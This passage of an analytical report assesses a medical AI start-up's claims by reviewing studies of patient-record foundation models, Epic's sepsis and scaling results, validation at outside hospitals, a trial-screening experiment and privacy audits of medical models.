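The pretrained models far outperformed boosted trees when there was little data per patient, but boosted trees beat every fine-tuned model when the models used the full record, even with fewer than 200 cases to learn from. CLMBR and Llama did worse with more data. Fine-tuning Llama on all codes took 110 hours on four graphics processors, while the record models needed under five minutes on one for this dataset.

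The last row is the most interesting for Aevius because it tests the same design as Aevius's, with a general-purpose language model in the middle. The researchers had the language model turn the text of the record into a vector and fitted a small prediction head to that, rather than asking the model for a prediction. The AUROC of 0.908 is the highest of 26 combinations of model, format and head, so its lead of 0.005 over boosted trees is best read as a tie. But the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.65, against 0.52 for boosted trees, which suggests considerably fewer false alarms among the patients with the highest predicted risks.

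In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) tested this design more broadly, on 15 tasks and 6,739 Stanford patients. They wrote each record as a document of up to 4,096 tokens, with the latest vital signs and test results near the top and the most recent visits first. GTE-Qwen2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, produced the vectors. Its average AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.769 for CLMBR, which was trained on records from the same hospital system, and 0.719 for boosted trees on counts. Joining the vectors from CLMBR and GTE-Qwen2 gave 0.786, so each model's vectors contained useful information that the other's lacked.

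Qwen2's lead over the counting baseline came almost entirely from predicting abnormal laboratory results, one of the four groups of tasks, where it scored 0.865 against 0.728. On average across the other three groups, Qwen2 scored 0.718, the counting baseline 0.716 and CLMBR 0.748. Qwen2's input documents listed up to three recent values for each common test, marked as low, normal or high, while the baseline had only counts. Qwen2's lead may therefore mostly reflect access to recent test results rather than an understanding of medicine.

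Language models do have one clear practical advantage. They read the name of a disease in words, so they don't depend on a fixed list of codes. Mao and colleagues left CLMBR out of their three larger datasets because too many codes had no match in its vocabulary. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) left it out of its asthma tasks for the same reason. (Count tables avoid the problem too, since their columns are whatever codes the hospital uses.)

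Aevius's argument holds for a chatbot that rereads the record for each question, but a language model can also read the record once and produce a reusable vector. However, Hegselmann and colleagues included the question in the encoder's instructions, so each patient got a different vector for each task, and Mao and colleagues found that adding instructions usually raised the scores. So far, the best results from language models do seem to involve rereading the record for every question, as Aevius says. Measuring how much accuracy they would lose with one vector per patient for all tasks would settle the matter.

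Most of these results come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, which date from 2024, so the scores are better read as a minimum for what text-only models can do. Researchers have started to test newer models on the same Stanford benchmark. *EHR-RAG* (2026) uses GPT-5 to predict outcomes from long records after a search step picks out the relevant parts, and compares it with both CLMBR and logistic regression on counts. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* asks GPT-5 mini for a yes or no ten times and uses the share of yeses as the risk. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so even these tests use models more than a year older than those a hospital could use today.

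### What each added modality contributes

Aevius also argues that images and other specialised data hold information that text and codes lack. Two studies used MIMIC-IV, the Boston research database, to measure the gain from adding modalities one at a time. Liu and colleagues added them to a next-event model that already had diagnoses, drugs and vital signs. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, encoded each modality separately, joined the vectors and fitted a logistic regression. Their structured data were more limited, with only demographics and vital signs from the first day in intensive care.

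| Data | Next-event model: death in intensive care | Joined vectors: death in hospital | Joined vectors: stay over three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.865 | 0.878 | 0.841 |
| Plus chest X-rays | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.843 |
| Plus heart traces | 0.870 | not tested | not tested |
| Plus notes | 0.875 | 0.894 | 0.853 |
| Plus X-rays and notes | not tested | 0.892 | 0.850 |
| Plus all three | 0.846 | not tested | not tested |

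Notes helped a little in every test, X-rays added almost nothing, and combining all the modalities was worse than adding notes alone. The gains in the first column are also fragile, because when Liu and colleagues changed only how strongly the model compressed the notes, the AUROC ranged from 0.858 to 0.877, a wider range than the gain from any modality.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, the notes were radiology reports, doctors' written descriptions of X-rays and other scans. For predicting death, the reports added 0.017 and the X-ray images added 0.002. This counts against the claim that images don't fit into text, because most of the useful information for these outcomes was in the text.

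The weak results from images have other possible explanations. Many patients had no X-ray before the time of prediction, and Yu and colleagues found that images mattered considerably more among patients with no missing data. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model trained on all the data at once relies on the plentiful codes and never learns to use the sparser images, in which case better training could help.

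These numbers also can't be applied directly to Aevius. Vital signs and blood tests are already very informative about who will die in intensive care within days, so an X-ray can add little. Tissue slides and genomes could add much more for cancer patients, and an ablation of Apollo on patients who have slides would be better evidence than either study. The two studies do show that adding a modality doesn't always improve a forecast.

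A model pretrained for one type of data can perform worse on it than methods that use no pretraining. Yu and colleagues tried Moment, a general-purpose model for data that change over time, on the patients' vital signs. For predicting death, its vectors gave an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.854 for plain hourly averages and 0.878 for a small network trained on the hospital's own data.

### Epic's models and the effect of scale

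Pretraining may only need more data, and the best evidence on this comes from Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for their records. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained three next-event models on structured data from 118 million patients, keeping a tenth of them for testing. The paper calls the models Comet, but Epic now calls them Curiosity, according to its *Comet, a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*. The data contain 115 billion events, more than four times as many as Apollo's. However, Apollo's data have more events per patient and include notes and images, which Epic's models lack.

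The researchers first trained many smaller models at four fixed computing budgets and noted which size did best at each. If $C$ is the computation used for training, the best number of parameters $N$ and of training tokens $D$ grow as follows:

$$N \propto C^{0.520}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.512}$$

With ten times the computation, developers should make the model about 3.3 times larger and train it on about 3.3 times as many tokens. These scaling factors are close to those for ordinary text, but the ratio of tokens to parameters is much higher, at around 1,000 compared with about 20 in the best-known study of text. Epic's largest model has a billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, which took about 12 passes through the data. A company with one hospital system's records would run short of fresh data much sooner.

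Waxler and colleagues estimated risks from simulated futures, as ETHOS does. Their largest set of comparisons covers 32 outcomes in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. Averaging the paper's scores gives these results:

| Model | Average AUROC over 32 outcomes |
|---|---|
| Epic, 62 million parameters | 0.796 |
| Epic, 119 million parameters | 0.808 |
| Epic, 1 billion parameters | 0.835 |
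| Best task-specific model | 0.832 |

Larger models clearly performed better, although the largest took about 200 times as much computation to train as the smallest. The largest model scored higher than the task-specific models on 14 outcomes, tied on two and scored lower on 16. The abstract's phrase for all 78 tasks, "generally outperformed or matched", is a bit generous for these outcomes. However, the task-specific models learned from up to five million labelled histories per outcome, while Epic's models used no labels, so roughly matching them is impressive.

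However, the main baseline had less information about test results than Epic's model. Epic's system uses two tokens for each result, such as "HbA1c" and "highest tenth", and the baseline was boosted trees trained on separate counts of these tokens. The counts don't show whether "highest tenth" belongs to HbA1c or to cholesterol. Epic's largest model did best where such values matter, winning on seven of the eight kidney disease outcomes and tying on the other. It lost on all eight outcomes for patients with high cholesterol, which were mostly heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. Adding the latest kidney test result to the count table might well have eliminated some of the wins. The researchers also tried a task-specific transformer that kept the results in order, but only on some tasks.

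Waxler and colleagues ran a separate test on 18 liver, pancreas, gallbladder and joint diseases. For pancreatic cancer, Epic's largest model scored 0.818 and the baseline scored 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. But they had trained the baseline on a much broader group of patients and then tested it among people with similar diseases, so the result mostly shows that a model can fail at a task it was not trained for.

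The results for hospital operations are more convincing. The largest model had an AUROC of 0.770 for predicting readmission within 30 days, against 0.718 for the best task-specific model. Its forecasts of length of stay were off by 2.9 days on average, compared with 3.3.

On six rare new diagnoses, each affecting fewer than 1.5% of patients, Epic's largest model had the higher AUROC on only one but the higher area under the precision-recall curve on all six. This is probably due in part to how coarse simulated risks are. Even with 60 simulations, more than half of the patients with a 1% risk would get a prediction of zero. The model can't rank them above people at almost no risk, which lowers its AUROC, but it can still pick out the few at very high risk. A prediction head on a patient vector would avoid this problem.

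### One model for many questions, or the best model for each

For a hospital that wants to predict a single outcome and has plenty of past cases, boosted trees with recent test results as inputs are a better starting point than a foundation model. In the Columbia data, MOTOR scored highest on seven of the 14 tasks, three other pretrained models led on four between them, and the baseline led on the remaining three. Nobody could have known in advance which model would be best for a particular task, such as schizophrenia.

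The case for pretraining is stronger when labels are scarce. MOTOR's lead at Columbia was about twice as large with few labels as with many. But this pattern doesn't always hold. In the pancreatic cancer study, counts that included laboratory tests did about as well as the best vectors with fewer than 200 cases. The types of data available to the simpler method seem to matter as much as the number of cases.

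The evidence on rare outcomes conflicts, partly because the studies emphasise different scores. Epic's model did well on precision at the top of the list, which matters to a drug company that wants the 500 people most likely to develop a rare disease. It mostly scored lower than the comparison models on AUROC, which is the relevant score for a hospital that wants to rank everyone.

Aevius's best argument may be convenience. Building and tuning the simple models for all the Columbia tasks took 11 days of computing, partly because the researchers searched through many settings for each task. MOTOR took a day and a half to pretrain, and fitting all its prediction heads took about seven hours. A single simple model takes little computing, but a customer with 100 questions would need 100 of them built and maintained. For that customer, a shared representation could be worth buying even if it were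 no more accurate than models based on code counts.

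## Tests in other hospitals and trials in working care

Most hospitals that buy from Aevius would get a representation trained on other hospitals' patients, so external validation matters more to them than a held-out test. A trial in working care goes further by measuring whether using the model helps patients or staff.

### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

Unfamiliar codes are the most obvious obstacle, but patients differ too. In a general hospital, a low white cell count is a warning sign, but on a leukaemia ward almost everyone has one after chemotherapy, so it doesn't distinguish the patients in danger.

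Testing habits matter because a model can only use results that exist. If one emergency department draws blood from every patient on arrival and another waits for a doctor's order, the model will have much less data during a patient's first hour in the second department.

Record software can cause trouble even within one hospital. Researchers often develop a model on a cleaned-up database with standard names, while the live record uses the hospital's own. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) described the events in one Toronto children's hospital under both naming systems. The standard names produced 19,686 distinct descriptions and the hospital's own names produced 523,724, but only two descriptions appeared in both lists. A model like Apollo could therefore do well on a research database at Mass General Brigham and still need work to translate between naming systems before it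 ran on the wards there.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic put the model's AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83. A University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 stays at its own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

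A good part of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset to the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after doctors had already acted. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, as with the diuretic in the heart failure example.

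The result also depended on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the sites belonged to one hospital network, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates had the lowest scores. A higher rate doesn't lower an AUROC by itself, so those hospitals probably had sicker patients, among whom sepsis is harder to pick out. A test at just one of these nine hospitals could have made the model look anywhere from nearly worthless to passable.

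Some of Epic's other models lost less performance in outside tests. Its deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfer or death, averaged 0.79 in those tests, against 0.80 in Epic's own. One likely reason is that hospitals can agree more easily on whether a patient died or moved to intensive care than on whether a patient had sepsis. The end-of-life model fell from 0.89 to 0.76, but two of its three outside tests included only cancer patients. In the third, on adults aged 65 or older, it scored 0.82.

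#### Version 2

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can retune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Staff saw alerts only from version 2, while version 1 ran in the background. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Both versions scored the same patients under the same definition of sepsis, so this is much better evidence of progress than comparing version 2 with the 0.63 from 2021.

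| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital can't simply copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. The last row matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score, since Epic advises against using the score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. When those patients are included, the Michigan threshold catches about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

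All four health systems retuned the model before switching it on, so the study can't show how well it works without retuning. According to Epic, 95 organisations used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 still used version 1.

The AUROC in the table covers a whole stay, which favors a model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes. A doctor who gets an alert at 3 p.m. wants to know whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction against the next 12 hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.85. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate test of version 2, it fell from 0.86 per stay to 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A representation that refreshes with every new event produces many forecasts for each patient, so Aevius would face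 the same choice of scoring method, and a customer should ask for the score per forecast.

### Patient-record models outside their training data

#### PORTER: describing events in words

PORTER, the Toronto group's model, reduces differences between hospitals at the input, whereas retuning deals with them afterward. A small language model trained on biomedical terms converts a short description of each event, such as "Measurement: potassium", into a vector, so PORTER does not use a fixed list of input codes. Another hospital's "serum K+ level" should get a similar vector even if that name was not in PORTER's training data.

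Test results need a second step because language models are poor at judging the size of a number. PORTER calculates where a result lies within the laboratory's normal range, with 0 for the lower limit and 1 for the upper. If the range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.0, a result of 5.5 becomes (5.5 − 3.5) / 1.5, or 1.33. A small network turns this into two lists of numbers, γ and β, which adjust the vector for the description:

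$$h_{\text{fused}} = (1 + \gamma) \odot h_{\text{text}} + \beta$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists number by number. If the text vector is (0.4, −0.2, 0.6), γ is (0.5, 0, −0.5) and β is (0, 0.1, 0), the event's vector becomes (0.6, −0.1, 0.3). A transformer trained to predict the next event then processes the whole sequence in the usual way.

The researchers trained PORTER on data from 2.1 million patients at the children's hospital and compared it with an otherwise matching model with a fixed vocabulary. They also tested a version of PORTER that used a random vector for each description, to measure how much the meaning of the words contributed.

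| Average AUROC | Same hospital, standard names | Same hospital, local names | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with random vectors | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Fixed vocabulary from Toronto | 0.884 | could not run | 0.810 |
| Fixed vocabulary, trained on the target data | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.848 |

(The first two columns cover 74 tasks and the third covers 36, so the difference between Toronto and Boston is only partly a loss of accuracy.)

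Describing events in words clearly helped when the names changed. With local names, PORTER's AUROC was 0.068 higher than that of the version with random vectors. Guo and colleagues report that PORTER reached 97.1% of the AUROC of a model trained on those names, but this slightly overstates its success because guessing already gives 0.5. PORTER's improvement over guessing was about 93% of that model's.

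PORTER's benefit in Boston was small. The fixed-vocabulary model discarded 69% of the events there but still came within 0.013 of PORTER, and PORTER closed only about a third of the gap to a model trained in Boston. One reason may be that the Boston data already used the same standard naming system, so many common events matched. Even so, it is impressive that a model trained on children (median age 7 at admission in the test data) worked at all on adults (median age 54).

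However, the researchers fitted new prediction heads on Boston patients with known outcomes. The test therefore shows that PORTER's representation works elsewhere, but a hospital would still need its own past cases to get a forecast from it, an arrangement that suits Aevius's plan.

#### Delphi-2M: from Britain to Denmark

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained *Delphi-2M* on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research study, to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. They then tested it on data from 1.93 million Danes without refitting it. The average AUROC was 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark, and the diseases that were easy to predict in one country tended to be easy to predict in the other.

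This is the best evidence here that patterns of disease carry over between health systems. The Danish data lacked body mass index, smoking and alcohol, so missing inputs may explain part of the small loss in performance. The British test left a one-year gap before counting diagnoses, which excludes many that were already imminent. But Delphi-2M mainly uses dates and diagnoses, in a coding system that both countries share, while the notes, slides and laboratory results that Apollo uses vary much more from place to place.

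Delphi-2M may still be poorly calibrated in Denmark because it learned patterns in how UK Biobank collects its data. For British participants with any hospital record, it predicted diseases that appear only in hospital records at an average of ten times the rate it predicted for those without one, partly because the study had no hospital data for some people. The Danish diagnoses came from a national hospital register, so the same pattern could raise the predicted risks of nearly everyone with a diagnosis.

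#### HealthFormer: four outside groups

HealthFormer, from the Weizmann Institute and Nvidia, was trained on a much smaller group, just over 15,000 people, but with far more detailed measurements, including sleep, blood sugar and gut bacteria. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) used the model without adjusting it to predict measurements in four outside groups. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the true values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

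| Group | Measurements compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 338 | 0.52 |
| UK Biobank | 74 | 0.52 |
| NHANES, a US health survey | 37 | 0.39 |
| Framingham Heart Study, US | 8 | 0.45 |
| PNP3, an Israeli nutrition trial | 29 | 0.70 |

The model may have lost accuracy in Britain despite the equal scores in the first two rows, because the 74 shared measurements may be easier to predict than the full 338. Comparing both groups on the same 74 measurements would show whether it did.

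To predict disease risk, the researchers fitted a new model on UK Biobank participants using HealthFormer's vectors. It predicted 27 of 30 outcomes better than age, sex and body mass index did. It also beat established risk scores in every comparison, by 0.17 for stroke on a scale similar to AUROC. Fitting the model to British participants gave HealthFormer an advantage that ready-made scores normally lack.

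Lutsker and colleagues also tested predictions of how people respond to treatment. HealthFormer predicted the direction of the effect correctly in all 41 comparisons from published randomised trials, and its estimate fell within the trial's margin of error in 30. This goes further than most patient-record models, but the direction is often easy to guess, as with a statin lowering cholesterol.

In the nutrition trial, the model's predictions of each person's change over six months had an average correlation of 0.64 with the actual changes. Those predictions used diet logs, glucose readings and other tests collected during the six months. With only the information available at the start, when a doctor would choose a diet, the correlation was 0.39. Some of that correlation may come from unusually high readings drifting back towards normal, which happens on any diet.

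#### Aladynoulli: three biobanks

A different team at Mass General Brigham worked on Aladynoulli, the model that appeared in Nature in 2026. It is a Bayesian model, so it starts with probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. It represents each person as a mixture of about 20 "signatures", groups of diseases that tend to occur together at certain ages. Genetic data help set the mixture, and each new diagnosis changes it. For example, a heart attack might increase the weight of a cardiovascular signature, which would raise the predicted risk of a stroke.

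According to Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes*, researchers applied the model to 348 diseases in more than 683,000 people from three biobanks (one of Mass General Brigham patients, UK Biobank and the American research programme All of Us) and found very similar signatures in each. This suggests that the signatures reflect biology more than one hospital's practices. The comparison doesn't test how well a model trained in Boston works when run unchanged in Britain. The public summaries also don't give accuracy by site, so there is no figure to compare with Delphi-2M's drop in accuracy.

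Topol reports in *Sarah Urbut*, a post named after the paper's lead author, that Aladynoulli had an AUROC of 0.89 for predicting coronary disease within a year, against 0.68 for a standard calculator. Doctors normally use that calculator to estimate ten-year risk, so a ten-year comparison is fairer. Dana-Farber reports in *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data* that the model also beat three heart risk calculators over ten years.

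### A randomised trial of finding trial patients

Of the uses Aevius names, selecting patients for trials has the clearest evidence from working care, although that evidence is for language models. RECTIFIER, the tool behind the spinout AIwithCare, finds relevant passages in a patient's notes and uses a language model to judge whether the patient meets each entry criterion.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes how researchers randomly assigned 4,476 possible participants in a heart failure study to screening by staff or by RECTIFIER. Staff briefly checked the patients RECTIFIER picked. Other employees then phoned the eligible patients without knowing which method had found them.

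| | RECTIFIER and staff | Staff only |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 | 284 |
| Enrolled | 35 | 19 |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Random assignment should have put about the same number of eligible patients in each group. The staff-only group therefore probably still contained about 170 eligible patients whom staff had missed or had not reached when the trial ended. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* reports that, at any given time, patients in the AI group were being found eligible at 1.78 times the rate of patients in the staff-only group.

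The effect on enrolment is less certain. The AI group enrolled almost twice as many people, but with only 54 enrolments in total, the true ratio could plausibly be from just above 1 to about 3. More than nine in ten eligible patients in both groups did not enrol, so there is a limit to how far faster screening can raise enrolment. The heart failure study compared two ways of providing education and remote help with medication, according to *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy*. Recruiting for a trial of an experimental drug may be harder. The AI screening trial took place in one health system, and three of its researchers hold shares in AIwithCare.

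*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a similar result from a randomised study in cancer, in which people working with AI were as accurate as people reading charts alone, and much faster. Staff checks are still worth keeping. TrialGPT, another language-model tool, judged 87.3% of individual criteria correctly, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*. If its errors were independent, it would judge every criterion correctly for only about 7% of patients in a trial with 20 criteria.

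RECTIFIER does better than that. In an earlier test on past records, it was 97.9% to 100% accurate on 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff (*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, a review). Aevius would need to beat this tool or find patients it misses. Mass General Brigham could test that by repeating the trial with a third group, in which a patient representation narrows the list before RECTIFIER reads the notes.

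### From a silent run to a trial of risk forecasts

Held-out tests and external validation both use past records, in which late results have arrived and staff have corrected many errors. The next step is a silent run, in which the hospital connects the model to its live records and stores the forecasts without showing them to staff. Researchers later compare the forecasts with what happened.

A silent run shows whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would get, and whether the predicted risks are accurate for today's patients. It can reveal problems like the missing blood counts at Michigan. For a three-year forecast of heart failure, a full silent run takes at least three years, although a hospital could check the first diagnoses after six months.

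It is also the last chance to measure accuracy before warnings affect care. Once staff act on a warning, they may prevent the illness, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the version 2 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

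Even perfect forecasts in a silent run can't show that patients would benefit from them. The doctor may already know what the model predicts, the alert may come too late, or there may be no good treatment. To test for a benefit, researchers have to show doctors the forecasts for some randomly chosen patients or wards, withhold them for others, and compare the patients' health.

One such trial, by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, found a benefit. An emergency department randomly assigned 598 patients to normal sepsis care or to the same care with an added warning for doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5). The trial tested the warning and the response to it together, so the pharmacists may account for much of the improvement.

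In a more recent study of Epic's model, staff at all four health systems saw version 2's alerts, but the study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

Long-range forecasts are harder to test because the benefit takes years to appear. In the earlier example, 7.5% of the patients flagged for heart failure developed it within three years. If preventive treatment cut that to 6%, a trial with conventional statistical standards would need about 4,400 flagged patients in each group to detect the difference. The hospital would have to score more than 40,000 people to find them, then wait three years. A large health system could do this, but a start-up with $22 million would struggle to pay for it alone.

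The published work on PORTER, Delphi-2M and HealthFormer doesn't include a trial in which doctors acted on the forecasts. Dana-Farber says the Aladynoulli team is still looking for ways to bring its model into clinical practice.

Apollo's only public results are from the first step, a test on held-out patients from its own hospital system. Neither its researchers nor Aevius appears to have published an external validation, a silent run or a trial in care, and Aevius has not published a held-out test of its own product either. A silent run of Apollo at Mass General Brigham would probably be the easiest next step, since the patients and most of the testing habits would be similar to those in its training data. External validation would take more work, because the researchers would need another health system with slides, notes and long histories for the same patients.

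## Studies of privacy leaks and unequal accuracy

A model with good average accuracy can still reveal private facts about the patients in its training data or perform much worse for some groups. Researchers have audited several medical models for these problems, though apparently not Apollo or any Aevius product.

### How a model can reveal a record

Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to what happened to each patient. For common histories, the model can do this by learning general patterns. If only one patient in the database has a rare disease, there is no pattern to learn, so the model can improve its predictions for that patient only by storing something about them. Language models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*. Someone who already knew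 the start of a rare history might be able to get the rest from the model.

A model can also reveal that a person was in its training data, because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. Researchers call testing for this membership inference. Membership reveals little more than where someone got care if the training data covers a whole health system, but it reveals that the person had cancer if the data covers only cancer patients. TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that learns of a patient's past cancer this way and raises their premium.

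Patient representations carry a more basic risk that doesn't depend on memorisation. A vector that predicts diseases well has to contain information about them. A hospital can use it to estimate a patient's risk of kidney failure, but someone else who holds it could estimate the patient's chance of HIV or depression. The vector still contains this information after the patient's name is removed, so a drug company that receives vectors is receiving health data.

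### Audits of patient-record models

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on coded patient records from MIMIC-IV. They varied what an outsider might know about a patient, from nothing, to the patient's age, to the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record. After removing codes directly related to a sensitive condition, they had the model simulate the patient's future many times and counted how often the condition appeared.

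Given only a patient's age, the model predicted infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62, and none of these conditions appeared in more than 30% of any patient's simulated futures. Given 50 codes, its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.75, and 387 predictions passed the 30% threshold, of which just under two-thirds were correct.

Some of this is ordinary medical inference. The model predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of CD8 immune cells, which might have made a doctor suspect it too. A more worrying case was a 48-year-old whose record showed little besides a history of falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of simulated futures, which the researchers flagged as possible memorisation. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so this may also be inference. As a check, the researchers changed patients' ages and reran the model. In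 two examples they describe, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model was using general patterns.

The researchers also tried to recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's patient vectors and did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. This is good for privacy, but Aevius couldn't aim for the same result, because a hospital would then be unable to predict substance abuse from the vectors.

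Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, compared training patients with held-out patients, which helps to separate memorisation from inference. They trained a next-event model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. For patients diagnosed with depression, they gave the model just enough of the record to single out the patient, leaving out the diagnosis. Depression appeared in 16.4% of simulated futures for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients, so being in the training data did not make disclosure more likely.

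The researchers also tested for memorisation using random labels, which a model could not infer from medical knowledge. They added a label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model. It recovered the labels of training patients with an AUROC of 0.549, compared with 0.500 for held-out patients, so it had memorised some information about individuals, but very little. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered nearly every label, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation. The main model had only 49.5 million parameters, and a larger one might memorise more.

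Models that learn from doctors' notes can leak far more. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, further trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on 378,035 notes that still contained names. They had it write notes about particular patients and checked whether these revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. For comparison, they did the same for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data.

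| What the auditor knew | Average AUROC, training patients | Lead over patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job and family details | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, birth date and latest appointment | 0.739 | 0.223 |

(The AUROC counts only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis in question.)

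The last row is alarming because a relative or a billing clerk could learn these details from an appointment reminder. With these details, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, and 95.9% of the generated notes contained passages copied from the patient's real notes. About 36% of the copied text was template wording, such as "negative for chest pain", which reveals little.

This is close to a worst case, because the researchers left the names in, chose only patients with a sensitive diagnosis, and did not give the model the further training that can make chatbots refuse such requests. But Apollo's data also include notes, so a customer of Aevius should ask whether the notes used in training contained names and whether any part of the product can generate text.

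### Risks that an average hides

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured membership risk for each patient separately. They used seven datasets of medical images, heart traces and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had trained on any given record and about 100 had not. They then compared the two groups' confidence about that record:

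$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence (in log-odds) with the record in or out of the training data, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and the mean confidence is 1.1 with the record and 1.0 without it, the AUROC is 0.56, which is little better than guessing. If the means are 3.0 and 1.0 instead, the AUROC is 0.998.

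Most patients scored close to 0.5, but a few scored close to 1. An average almost completely hides those few. If 9,990 patients score 0.5 and ten score 1, the average is 0.5005. Larger models were riskier. In a set of skin photographs, one in ten images scored 0.95 or more with the largest model, and none did with the smallest.

The risk also varied between groups of patients. The share of records from patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, was 126% higher among the most exposed 1% of emergency records than in the whole dataset. The share was 31% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for cancer patients. Small groups tended to be more exposed, which probably explains part of the difference.

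An attacker would still need access to the model and some of the patient's data. Knolle and colleagues also tested diagnostic models rather than foundation models, so nobody knows how many of Apollo's patients would be as exposed. But although Stibbe and colleagues found a low average, a few patients could still be highly exposed.

### Errors for returning patients

Memorisation can harm patients even without an attacker. A woman whose old heart traces were all normal might return with a heart attack, and a model trained on those traces might underestimate the probability that she is having one. Knolle, Menten and colleagues tested for this in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) by training models on patients' older records and applying them to later ones. Training on a patient's older records made the models miss new conditions significantly more often, but made them more accurate when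 the patient's health had not changed.

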